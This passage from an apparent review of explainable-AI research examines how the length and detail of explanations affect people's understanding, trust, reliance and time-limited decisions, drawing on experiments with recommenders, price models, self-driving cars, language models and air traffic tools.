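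Accuracy changed much less than response time. In the 2018 medicine version, people were slightly less accurate with each extra line and slightly more accurate with each new concept, perhaps because unfamiliar concepts made them concentrate. In the 2019 study, none of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people who found a question hard probably just took longer. More than half of the 2019 recruits didn't qualify for the analysis, and they might have made many more mistakes with long rule sets.

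The type of question also mattered. When Lage and colleagues varied the length of explanations, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about the effect of a changed fact than questions about what the system would recommend, and they got more of them wrong. A captain who wants to avoid another alert faces this harder type of question.

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, found the same difficulty with 340 people who predicted how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms. Participants saw a decision tree, a list of weights to multiply and add up, or both. The weights helped most with wine, where each property contributed more or less separately, and the tree helped most with mushrooms, where the properties interacted. People did significantly worse when they had to recall the tree than when they could read it, but not with the weights. A tree would probably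 suit the ship alert, which joins conditions with "and" and "or", as long as the operator can keep it on screen.

### The fullest explanations of a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues wanted to know whether leaving things out, or simplifying them, would help people form a mental model, an internal picture of how something works. They gave 17 people without a computer science background up to eight song recommendations, with explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked why the participant thought the system had chosen it. The four groups saw different explanations:

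| Explanation | How it explained the choice of song | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fullest | Some of the system's 100 decision trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium | One simplified tree | 10 | No |
| Sound but incomplete | Some of the system's 100 decision trees | 5 | No |
| Complete but unsound | A rule about one feature | 15 | Yes |

The researchers counted each person's correct statements about the system, subtracted the incorrect ones, and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. The highest score was 8.4. People given the fullest explanation had three of the top four scores, while most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium explanation to work best and the fullest one to overwhelm people.

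Soundness didn't help much without completeness. People who saw the real decision trees but no overview had some of the worst mental models. Participants in the two groups that saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more information an average of 7.0 times each, compared with 3.3 times in the other groups.

Seventeen people are too few to show which explanation is best. The medium group had five members and the other groups had four each, so one unusually attentive person could change a group's results considerably. Even if the explanations made no difference, some group would take at least three of the top four places about 12% of the time.

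The medium version also lacked the overview, which seems to have been useful. Half of the people who referred to the overview correctly described how the system chose artists. The medium version may therefore have failed because of what it left out, and a different explanation of the same length might have done better. The study does show that some people can learn a lot from a long explanation when they have the time (each session lasted up to two hours).

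### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four much larger experiments, with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some also saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its prices. Both models gave the same rounded prices for all the ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

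The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. Those who saw the two weights were best at predicting the model's prices. The published test statistics imply that they beat the other groups by about 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect. Those who saw eight weights did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights.

Being able to predict the model's prices didn't help people use the model. On ordinary apartments, people would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's prices. But those who saw the two weights followed the model no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature model without weights.

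Seeing the weights made people worse at noticing mistakes. The model priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high because it added the full amount for every bathroom. People who saw the weights corrected this less than people who didn't. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, which had 750 participants and prices closer to the US average.

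In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, it reappeared, except among those who read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the apartment itself.

Another possible cause is that participants in the first two experiments had to predict the model's price before giving their own, so people who had correctly predicted a price that was too high might have stayed close to it. The effect still appeared in the fourth experiment, which left out that step, so distraction is the more likely cause. The number of features had little influence on whether people noticed mistakes, and even two weights were enough to distract them.

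### Whether there is a best length

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, found some support for a middle length. They asked 24 professionals to judge an AI's answers to 15 reasoning questions. The answers were 42 to 150 words long, and seven of them had a false conclusion that the researchers had planted. The study's statistical model gave these chances of catching a false conclusion:

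| Length of answer | Caught the error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13–42% |
| Medium | 54% | 36–71% |
| Long | 31% | 17–49% |

The intervals are wide and overlap. The researchers also sorted the finished answers into three groups by length instead of setting the lengths in advance. There were only seven false conclusions across the three groups, so those in the medium-length answers may have happened to be easier to spot.

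Jüttner, Löffler and Buchmann (2025), in *Actionable Cybersecurity Notifications for Smart Homes*, did control length. They used a language model to write 60 warnings about hacked household devices, at three levels of technical complexity. Short warnings had two instructions and about 100 words, and long ones had four instructions and about 160 words. Each of 130 people rated 30 warnings from 1 to 7 for how understandable they were. These were the average ratings (the intermediate ones follow from the overall averages):

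| Complexity | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 4.16 | 4.12 |
| Intermediate | about 4.7 | about 4.4 |
| Expert | 3.82 | 3.37 |

Complexity had a large effect (partial η² = 0.37), and people rated intermediate warnings the most understandable regardless of their own technical skill. Length lowered the expert warnings' scores most, by about half a standard deviation, and made almost no difference to the beginner ones. The beginner warnings may have scored lower than they should have, because some contained awkward advice such as "consult a professional cybersecurity expert".

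Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, analysed more than 84,000 conversations that people in the US had with ChatGPT and Gemini about money and health. They counted how often users repeated a question or said that an answer had confused them. Longer answers were not consistently more confusing, and each extra 100 words was associated with roughly 25% lower odds that the user would repeat a question.

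The effect of length depended on the wording of the answer. In conversations about money, longer answers were associated with fewer requests for clarification when they contained many small linking words such as "the" and "of", but with more requests when they were dense with nouns, verbs and adjectives. Varied vocabulary was associated with fewer repeated questions when answers were short, but this association weakened as answers got longer.

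Wang and colleagues had no control over who received long answers, so they can't tell whether length caused any of these differences. Their measures also miss people who didn't understand an answer and gave up without asking.

### Why the results differ

These studies don't give a consistent best word count, partly because they use different standards for what counts as long. A 100-word text was short in the study by Jüttner and colleagues but longer than average in the one by Friedman and colleagues.

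The studies also added different kinds of information. Most of the extra lines in the alien experiments were rules that didn't apply to the question, and participants had to search through them. The extra pages about the music recommender described parts of the system people would otherwise have had to guess. Similarly, the captain would benefit from learning the date of the closure, but not from reading the rules for other zones.

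The tasks also differed. Checking one recommendation requires only the rules that apply to it, and anything else is a distraction, while learning how a whole system works requires most of the rules. Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast in conversations about money. People trying to learn about a subject had about 2.6 times the odds of asking for clarification, while those looking up a simple fact had lower odds than usual.

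Readers' knowledge probably matters more than these experiments suggest. Research on teaching has found that help meant for beginners can be redundant or even harmful for people who know the subject. Jüttner and colleagues found no such reversal, but about two-thirds of their participants rated their technical skill as above average and none rated it as very low. An engineer who has worked on the ship monitor for years might read its ten-line trace as three or four familiar chunks, while a new operator would have to read each line separately.

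### Feeling informed and being able to predict the system

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure understanding. Jüttner and colleagues asked people how understandable a warning was, but didn't check whether they could follow it. Such ratings may partly reflect how much effort an explanation takes. In the alien experiments, people rated longer rule sets as harder to use even though their accuracy hardly changed.

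People can also be wrong about what an explanation covers. Every participant in the music study had a complete list of the features the recommender used, but each at some point assumed that it used something else, such as the tone of the singer's voice. Those with the complete but unsound explanation rated it as slightly more sound than complete, so their sense of how well informed they were was a poor guide to what was wrong with the explanation.

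Asking people to predict what the system will do is a better test, because they can get the answer wrong. But *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, which used this test, treats prediction as only one part of understanding. The result also depends on which cases the researchers choose. For example, an operator who didn't know that the ship monitor takes radio reports into account could still predict most of its alerts.

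Someone who predicts a system's output perfectly may still be unable to tell when it is wrong. In the apartment experiments, the people who best predicted the model's prices were among those who corrected its worst price the least. To find out whether an operator can spot a false alert, researchers have to include false alerts in the test.

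## How detail changes trust and acceptance

People often have to accept or reject an AI system's output without being able to tell whether it is right. The amount of detail in an explanation can sway their decision. A long explanation can lead them to trust an unreliable system by making it seem thorough, or to distrust a reliable one by revealing harmless flaws.

### When people prefer simple or complex explanations

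Psychologists have found preferences for both simple and complex explanations. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, a study of medical apps, describes an experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall about a woman who had gained weight and felt tired and sick. People preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had stopped exercising and had both mononucleosis and a stomach virus. This makes sense if the causes are about equally common. If each of the four independently applied to 1% of women, pregnancy would be 10,000 times as likely as the other three together (1 in 100 against 1 in a million).

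In experiments about the diseases of invented aliens, Lombrozo (2007) also found that people generally preferred simpler explanations. But according to Blom and colleagues, when participants knew how probable the explanations were, they chose the more probable one even if it was more complex.

Zemla and colleagues (2017) found the opposite with everyday explanations from the internet. People rated explanations higher when they were longer and when they included more causal mechanisms, perhaps because people wanted enough causes to make the event seem inevitable. They also rated explanations higher when the writer seemed to be an expert, so part of the effect could come from long explanations sounding more expert.

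Johnson and colleagues, whose work Blom and colleagues also summarise, think that people treat simplicity and complexity as clues to different parts of the same calculation:

P(H | E) ∝ P(H) × P(E | H)

A simple explanation (H) tends to have a higher P(H), its probability before anyone looks at the evidence (E), because fewer things have to be true. But a complex explanation tends to have a higher P(E | H), the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true, because several causes can account for more of the evidence.

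Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. They wrote scenarios that described an event with either one detail or three. In different studies, participants predicted how complex a satisfying explanation would be, wrote their own explanations, or rated ones they were given. People were more satisfied with complex explanations in both kinds of scenario, but this preference was stronger when the event was complex.

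Bechlivanidis and colleagues found that people liked detail even when they considered it irrelevant to the event, but rated concrete wording lower when it failed to show how one thing caused another. The liking for irrelevant detail is worrying for AI explanations, because a designer could make an explanation more appealing by adding facts unrelated to the decision.

Like Blom and colleagues, these psychologists mostly measured which explanation people preferred or found satisfying, not whether they would act on it. The diagnosis experiments also compared rival accounts of what happened, such as pregnancy and a stomach virus, whereas a short and a long AI explanation of a ship alert usually describe the same causes.

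A longer explanation of the alert could even give a careful reader more reason to doubt it. Suppose there had been no radio report, so the alert depended on the other five facts, and each had an independent 95% chance of being correct. The chance that all five were correct would be only 77% (0.95⁵). Shortening the explanation would not change this probability, but a reader needs the full list of facts to calculate it.

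### Explaining a disappointing grade

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) describes an experiment inspired by a university class in which some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. The instructor calmed the students by promising to correct for this statistically, but upset them again by announcing both the original and adjusted grades.

The experiment involved 103 people in an online course who graded each other's essays. An algorithm then adjusted the grades for how strict and how accurate each grader was. Students saw one of three messages, chosen at random, and answered questions about the grading, which Kizilcec combined into a trust score from 0 to 6:

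| Message | Trust after a lower grade than expected | Trust after a grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade, in one sentence | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and how the adjustment worked | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The same, plus the original grades and adjustments | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed students trusted the system significantly less than the others with the shortest and longest messages, but not with the medium message. Kizilcec concludes that some transparency restores trust but too much destroys it again, and that the message doesn't matter to people who get the grade they expect. The averages don't quite fit this conclusion, since about two-fifths of the narrowing came from satisfied students giving lower ratings with the medium message than with the shortest one.

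The same algorithm produced the grades in all three groups, so its quality can't explain the differences in trust. In earlier research, similar adjustments made peer grades 30% more accurate. The full breakdown therefore seems to have lowered trust in a procedure that was better than the simple average most students thought they were getting. The shortest message encouraged that belief by inaccurately describing the algorithm's adjusted grade as "the grade you received from your peers".

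Kizilcec offers two reasons why the longest message did badly. It may have confused students, who rated their understanding lower than those who got the medium message, or it may have drawn their attention back to their disappointing grades. Confusion would lower the trust score directly, because one of its four questions was about how well students understood the grading.

The averages are imprecise because the 103 students were spread over six groups. Kizilcec compared disappointed and satisfied students who received the same message but didn't separately test the drop from 3.72 to 2.77. The longest message also added individual grades, a different kind of information, so a longer account of how the adjustment worked might not have had the same effect.

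### Passengers who hear about a car's mistakes

Detailed explanations can also reveal real faults. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) put 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. Each person took three rides, of about four minutes each, in an automated car that explained its actions aloud.

On one ride, the explanations were vague. The car called pedestrians "road users", and everything from bicycles to cars was a "vehicle". On the other two rides, the explanations were specific and exposed mistakes in what the car's sensors had recognised. One of these rides had a single wrong explanation out of 22, in which the car mistook another car for a van. The other had 12 wrong out of 24, including one that described a green traffic light as switched off. The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride. These were the average ratings on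 a scale from 1 to 7:

| Explanations | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Felt like taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 5% errors | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 50% errors | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious on the ride with many errors than on either other ride. They also felt less safe than on the ride with few errors, and pressed a button to report worry or confusion an average of 4.9 times, compared with 1.6. The paper's abstract implies that vague explanations made people feel less safe than specific ones, but the difference from the ride with few errors was only 0.04 points and wasn't significant.

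*Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), an earlier report that also had 39 participants, likewise found no significant difference in perceived safety between vague and specific explanations. More participants thought about taking over at certain points with specific explanations, so detail may make passengers more watchful without making them feel unsafe.

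The extra anxiety that came with transparency was reasonable, even though Omeiza and colleagues designed the errors to have no effect on the driving. Passengers couldn't know that the errors were harmless. If a car misidentifies half of what it describes, they have reason to worry about the next junction, even after four minutes of faultless driving.

The vague explanations kept passengers calm, but they would have sounded the same whether the car misidentified 5% of objects or 50%, so passengers couldn't use them to tell good perception from bad. With the specific explanations, passengers could tell the difference, and they felt about one point safer in the car with better perception. It's unclear whether passengers need this information, since they couldn't take control in this study and might not be able to in a real automated taxi. Knowing about the errors would be valuable to an engineer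 or a remote operator who can intervene.

### Longer explanations from language models

Anyone can see the mistake when a self-driving car labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, but mistakes in a language model's answer can be much harder to spot, particularly for someone who doesn't know the subject.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. In the experiment that varied explanation length, 179 people each judged 40 answers to exam or trivia questions. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

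People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The evidence for the difference between long and short explanations was strong, as the data were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it didn't (a Bayes factor of 25).

The extra confidence from long explanations did not appear to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. In a related experiment, the probabilities the models assigned to their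 own answers separated right from wrong much better, with scores of about 0.75 to 0.78.

AUC measures only whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who raised every estimate by ten percentage points would have the same AUC but could become badly overconfident. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches the share of answers that are right. They sorted the estimates into ranges and calculated:

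calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |average confidenceₘ − share correctₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of estimates in range m and N is the total number. If people are on average 90% confident about a group of answers and only 60% of those answers are right, that group contributes an error of 30 percentage points, weighted by its size.

Changing the wording to match the model's own confidence did help. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the confidence expressed in the explanation matched the model's own, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This improvement didn't require more detail, since a phrase as short as "I am not sure" can express uncertainty.

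The models in the study, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, are old, and today's models would get far more of the questions right. Most participants also lacked the knowledge to check the answers. When they overruled the model on exam questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. By contrast, a ship operator who knows the local waters might use the detail in a long explanation to find a mistake. The explanations were also written to support answers the models had already chosen, so even a persuasive one was not a record of how the model reached its answer.

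Length may matter much less once an answer contains a reasonable argument. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about an invented city that planned a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for risks, and an AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the danger. Every version of the assistant used the same counterarguments, but some were friendlier, and some explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job or hobbies.

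These analogies lengthened the average answer from about 98 words to 119, but neither length nor readability predicted how much confidence people lost in the experts. The shorter, neutral version without analogies was the most persuasive, reducing confidence by 11.5 points out of 100. When only analogies were added, confidence fell by 4.4 points, possibly because the analogies diluted the argument.

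This is consistent with the earlier result. Steyvers and colleagues compared a single sentence with explanations up to about 13 times as long, which also gave reasons. Yazan and colleagues compared answers that differed in length by about a fifth and contained the same arguments. They also didn't vary length separately from style, so their study can't rule out an effect of length. The experiments suggest that giving more reasons makes people more confident, while a few extra words without new reasons may not.

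Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested explanations from a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed 128 people charts from methods such as LIME and SHAP, which explained predictions about credit, heart attacks, faulty circuit boards and similar subjects. The charts were shown with and without a written explanation by the model. On five-point scales, the written explanation raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and of their trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. People who rarely used such charts gained the most.

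Nearly all the increase in trust went together with an increase in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues point out that people may have understood the charts better, or only felt that they did. The researchers didn't test comprehension or check whether people trusted correct predictions more than incorrect ones. They also compared some text with none, so the results don't show whether longer text would have worked better than shorter text.

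Some of the extra trust may have come from claims about accuracy that the texts added to their descriptions of the charts. The model was instructed to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy, and the text about circuit boards stated that these charts had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%. That is a good reason to think the charts are useful, but it doesn't show whether the highlighted part of this board is faulty.

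Truss and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which explanations improved people's performance overall, though the effect seems to depend on the type of explanation, the task and the user's expertise. This result is about having any explanation at all, so it isn't evidence that longer explanations work better.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Trust ratings are a poor substitute for observing people's behavior. In the flood-barrier study, people who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's honesty and impartiality less but were more likely to follow its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, separates measures of trust, reliance and appropriate reliance.

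Reliance is easier to measure when people decide both before and after seeing the AI's advice. Researchers can then calculate the switch fraction, which is the share of those who initially disagreed with the AI who changed their decision to match it. Among the 291 people who initially approved the experts' budget, 166 rejected it after talking to the assistant, a switch fraction of 57%. Yazan and colleagues invented a scenario in which neither side was right, so they can't say whether switching was a mistake.

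Measuring appropriate reliance requires cases with known answers. For decisions to accept or reject, two simple measures are:

good decisions = correct outputs accepted + incorrect outputs rejected

discrimination = share of correct outputs accepted − share of incorrect outputs accepted

Suppose an operator reviews 100 ship alerts, of which 80 are correct and 20 are false. These invented figures show how a longer explanation could make the operator accept more alerts and decide worse:

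| | Short explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts accepted (of 80) | 68 | 72 |
| False alerts accepted (of 20) | 4 | 14 |
| All alerts accepted | 72 | 86 |
| Good decisions | 84 | 78 |
| Discrimination | 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65 | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |

The operator with the long explanation makes 78 good decisions, two fewer than an operator would make by accepting every alert without reading anything. A manager who looked only at acceptance would still think the long explanation was a success.

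Counting good decisions treats rejecting a correct alert and accepting a false one as equally serious mistakes. With the long explanation, the operator wrongly rejects 8 correct alerts instead of 12, but sends a patrol boat to 14 innocent ships instead of 4. If letting an illegal fishing boat go is more than 2.5 times as serious as a wasted trip, the long explanation results in less harm overall, even though the operator is worse at telling true alerts from false ones. Researchers should therefore report the number of each kind of mistake, not just the total number of good decisions.

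People can also rely too much on information that doesn't help them decide. *From Opacity to Transparency*, a study of job interviews assessed with AI, found that evaluators who saw the AI's scores anchored on them and discounted their own judgement. The scores didn't distinguish honest candidates from deceptive ones, so the extra information didn't help evaluators spot deception.

### What would show that trust was better founded

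If added detail helps people judge when to trust an AI, they should accept more correct outputs, fewer incorrect ones, or both, and a gain on one shouldn't be outweighed by a loss on the other. Testing this requires mistakes that the detail could reveal, such as false ship alerts caused by an outdated zone map. Operators who see the map's date should reject more of these false alerts than operators who don't, while accepting about as many correct ones.

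The experiment should also include a padded explanation that is as long as the detailed one but omits the date. If operators accept more alerts with the padded version than with the short one, length alone is influencing them. If only the dated version helps them reject alerts from the old map, the benefit comes from the information in it.

Trust ratings can still be useful if researchers compare systems of different quality. People should trust the better system more, and more detailed explanations should widen that gap. By this standard, the drop in how safe people felt in the car that made many errors was partly a success, but a full test would also have needed vague explanations for both cars.

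None of these experiments meets all the requirements. Steyvers and colleagues came closest, since they varied length and knew which answers were right. They found that longer explanations didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. But their participants mostly couldn't check the answers, so the result may not apply to experts.

Such tests also need many cases in which the AI is wrong. Suppose researchers expect a detailed explanation to raise the share of false alerts that operators reject from 50% to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 170 independent judgements of false alerts for each version of the explanation. The 24 professionals in Friedman and colleagues' study of answer length could have made at most 168 judgements of false conclusions across all three lengths.

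## Operators who must act in limited time

Most of the experiments on understanding and trust had no time limit. An operator who spots every false alert when given ten minutes may miss many in twenty seconds.

### Adding up the time

An explanation can only affect a decision if it fits this condition:

computing time + reading time + deciding time ≤ time available

Reading time is the easiest part of an explanation's delay to estimate. Brysbaert's 2019 review of 190 studies found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, or about four words per second. The time needed to compute an explanation varies much more. LIME, for example, took under three seconds to explain a prediction from a random forest but about ten minutes for one from a large image network.

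Suppose the operator has 20 seconds to respond to the ship alert, the system needs 3 seconds to produce an explanation, and the operator needs 5 seconds to decide after reading it. Rounded to the nearest second, the three explanations of the alert would take:

| Explanation | Words | Computing | Reading | Deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 94 | 3 s | 24 s | 5 s | 32 s |
| List of causes | 14 | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | 12 s |
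| One sentence | 13 | 3 s | 3 s | 5 s | 11 s |

The full record would arrive 12 seconds late, and a faster computer could save only 3 of those seconds. With the image network, computing the explanation alone would take 30 times as long as the operator has, so shortening the text wouldn't help. The system would have to prepare the explanation in advance or use a faster method.

These reading times are probably too low for anything complicated, because the operator also has to work out how the facts fit together. In the first alien study, eight extra lines of rules added about half a minute.

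Alerts can also queue up. If 100 arrive in an hour, the operator has an average of 36 seconds for each. Reading the full record and deciding would take 48 minutes in total, compared with about 14 minutes for the sentence.

Frequent replanning also limits how long an explanation can be. Agent Mallard, the air traffic program, replans every few seconds, so an explanation that takes 20 seconds to read could describe a plan it has already dropped. But Kent and colleagues tied the program's instructions to conditions instead of clock times, so an instruction and its reason still make sense if the wind delays an aircraft.

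### A time limit for each level of detail

Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, set time limits of this kind for controllers in the tower at Alicante airport in Spain. Their assistant suggests the order in which aircraft should use the single runway. They started from a six-level scheme for military information systems, in which the shortest summary takes about 10 seconds to absorb and the complete data more than an hour. After testing early designs with controllers, they kept four levels and shortened the times. The last column shows how many words a person could read in each time at 238 words per minute:

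| Level | What the controller sees | Time to absorb | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected traffic | Under 5 s | 20 |
| 2 | The new order and the main reason for a change | Under 10 s | 40 |
| 3 | The data and steps behind the change | Under 1 min | 240 |
| 4 | A log of all changes, for use after the shift | 1–5 min | 240–1,190 |

The controllers said they might need only the suggested order and a brief reason at peak times, and could look at the detailed steps when traffic was calmer.

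The level 2 text is well under its limit, at about ten words that take two or three seconds to read. It consists of the phrase "Expected time to use the runway", a time and, if the order has changed, the aircraft's new position. However, the expected time is an output of the program that calculates the order, so the text doesn't explain why one aircraft should go before another. The controller can still check the time, and has a reason to doubt the order if an aircraft has slowed down and its expected time looks too early.

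These times are design targets, not measurements of how quickly controllers absorbed the information. Venditti and colleagues had tried the design only with simple prototypes and planned a test with a realistic one for the end of 2025.

### What the machine is doing, why, and what it expects

The Alicante levels differ mainly in how much they show. In 2014, Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a scheme that sorts information by the question it answers. They called it situation awareness-based agent transparency. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, and the scheme has a level for each. Suppose the ship monitor can send a drone to photograph the suspected ship:

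- Level 1 is what the machine is doing: "Drone 2 is flying to point P to photograph the ship."
- Level 2 is why: "It is the closest drone with enough fuel to return."
- Level 3 is what the machine expects to happen, including how uncertain it is: "It will arrive in nine minutes, and there is an 80% chance that the ship will still be in the closed area."

A higher level doesn't have to be longer or more detailed. An operator with only a few seconds might learn most from level 3, since a patrol boat that could arrive in five minutes would be a better choice than the drone.

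Mercado and colleagues tested the scheme in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Thirty people managed simulated unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent that recommended plans, some of them wrong. Participants saw level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, or all three. When they saw more levels, they were better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones, and they trusted the agent more. Neither their mental workload nor their response times increased.

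Surprisingly, people could read more without taking longer. The extra information may have saved them from working it out themselves. It may also have slowed them slightly, but by too little for a study of 30 people to detect. Each condition added a level to the previous ones, so later conditions contained both more kinds of information and more of it. The experiment therefore can't show whether level 3 would have worked as well without level 2.

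More information can also make people less careful. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), Wright and colleagues had people guide a simulated convoy with help from an agent that recommended route changes. People who saw the agent's reasons were less likely to accept wrong recommendations than people who saw none. But when the agent also showed how old its information was, people accepted wrong recommendations more often again. The age of a report could have been useful, like the date of the zone map, but participants had to work out for themselves what it meant for the route while busy with other tasks.

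### The pattern across experiments

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments of this kind in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. In some, people responded to a system's proposals; in others, they supervised systems that acted by themselves; and in the rest, they only monitored.

Showing more of a system's workings tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload, at least when people responded to proposals or supervised. The results varied with the task, the type of system, and how well the designers had built the information into the display people already used. That last factor matters when time is short, because looking at a second screen takes time even if the explanation there is brief.

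The review supports giving operators reasons as well as recommendations. It gives less support for saying they can have as much detail as they like without drawbacks, because the experiments tested specific displays researchers had designed for specific tasks. Studies with professional air traffic controllers have also had less encouraging results.

### Controllers who preferred no explanation

Fennedy and colleagues summarise two European research projects on tools that propose ways for air traffic controllers to keep aircraft apart. One, called ARTIMATION, compared three displays and found that controllers preferred the simplest, a "black box" that showed only the proposed solution. The second display added green and red areas to show which other solutions the program had judged good or bad. The third added a timeline, a less efficient alternative, and advice on what to do if the controller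 acted late.

The other project, MAHALO, compared a plain line showing the proposed course, a diagram of the possible solutions, and the same diagram with a table of what the system was doing, when, how and why. On average, the amount of information made no detectable difference to the results, which included whether controllers accepted the advice and how high their workload was, though the extra information might still have helped in particular situations. Conformance, which is how closely the advice matched the controller's own way of solving such problems, did make a difference.

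Conformance and explanation can partly replace each other, because a controller who would have chosen the same solution has little need to ask why. Kent and colleagues therefore designed Mallard to choose from a library of standard manoeuvres that controllers know. Programs that search freely for the best routes often produce ones that look erratic to controllers. But a tool that always agreed with its users would be of little use, and explanation matters most when they disagree.

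Explanations may also have failed because they contained the wrong information. ARTIMATION used LIME, SHAP and a similar method to show which factors contributed to a delayed take-off. Controllers found one of the three charts easier to use than the others but criticised all of them because they couldn't see how the chosen factors mattered to their work. Showing the same factors in a shorter chart would have reduced reading time without making the information more relevant.

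In Fennedy and colleagues' interviews, eight controllers imagined a busy sector at peak traffic. Besides reports and talks with supervisors, six of the eight strongly needed explanations when they wanted to learn from the AI or understand why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. Most of these needs can wait until traffic thins, so controllers can want explanations and still prefer a screen without them while aircraft are converging.

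### Two air traffic agents

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports early findings on what controllers thought of two experimental agents that directed simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides only on the next instruction, while the other, Falcon, calculates complete plans for many aircraft at once. When controllers selected an aircraft, both agents showed which others were "relevant", meaning that they limited where the selected aircraft could safely go. Falcon also drew its plans on the screen as lines.

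The list of relevant aircraft was short, but controllers could use it to find a fault in Hawk. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers pointed out that the gap was closing at only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that speed, two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart would take 25 minutes to come within the minimum distance of 5. The controllers were able to conclude that Hawk was too cautious without seeing its rules or calculations, which the display didn't include.

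The operators appreciated Falcon's complete plans, but one commented that "it is a lot to interpret", and they found Hawk easier to follow. Hawk's behaviour could still baffle them. For example, it kept steering one aircraft long after a competent controller would have let it return to its own route, and the screen showed no reason for this.

The controllers were watching and commenting aloud, not directing the traffic, so they had more attention to spare than they would at work. If Falcon's plans were hard to interpret under those conditions, they would probably be harder to interpret in a live sector. The controllers' trust in the agents depended mainly on how well the agents controlled traffic. When an agent repeatedly failed to act early on a pair of aircraft, the controllers became more and more negative about it, which was reasonable because they could see the fault clearly.

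### One reason for a ship's manoeuvre

The supervisor of an automated ship faces a similar problem when the ship proposes a turn to avoid a collision. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, kept the explanation short by giving only one reason for preferring the turn to an alternative. Their planning program scores each possible manoeuvre by adding up seven costs, such as the risk of collision, breaches of the rules for avoiding collisions at sea, and departures from the planned course. It chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total. The explanation then mentions the cost f for which this difference is the most negative:

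f(proposed manoeuvre) − f(alternative)

Suppose these are the only costs that differ between a proposed turn and the original route (the numbers are invented):

| Cost | Proposed turn | Original route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 40 | −38 |
| Breaking the rules | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Leaving the planned course | 6 | 0 | +6 |
| Total | 8 | 45 | −37 |

The explanation would mention only the collision risk. An officer can't easily act on a cost of 40, so the program translates it into a distance, such as how close the two ships would pass.

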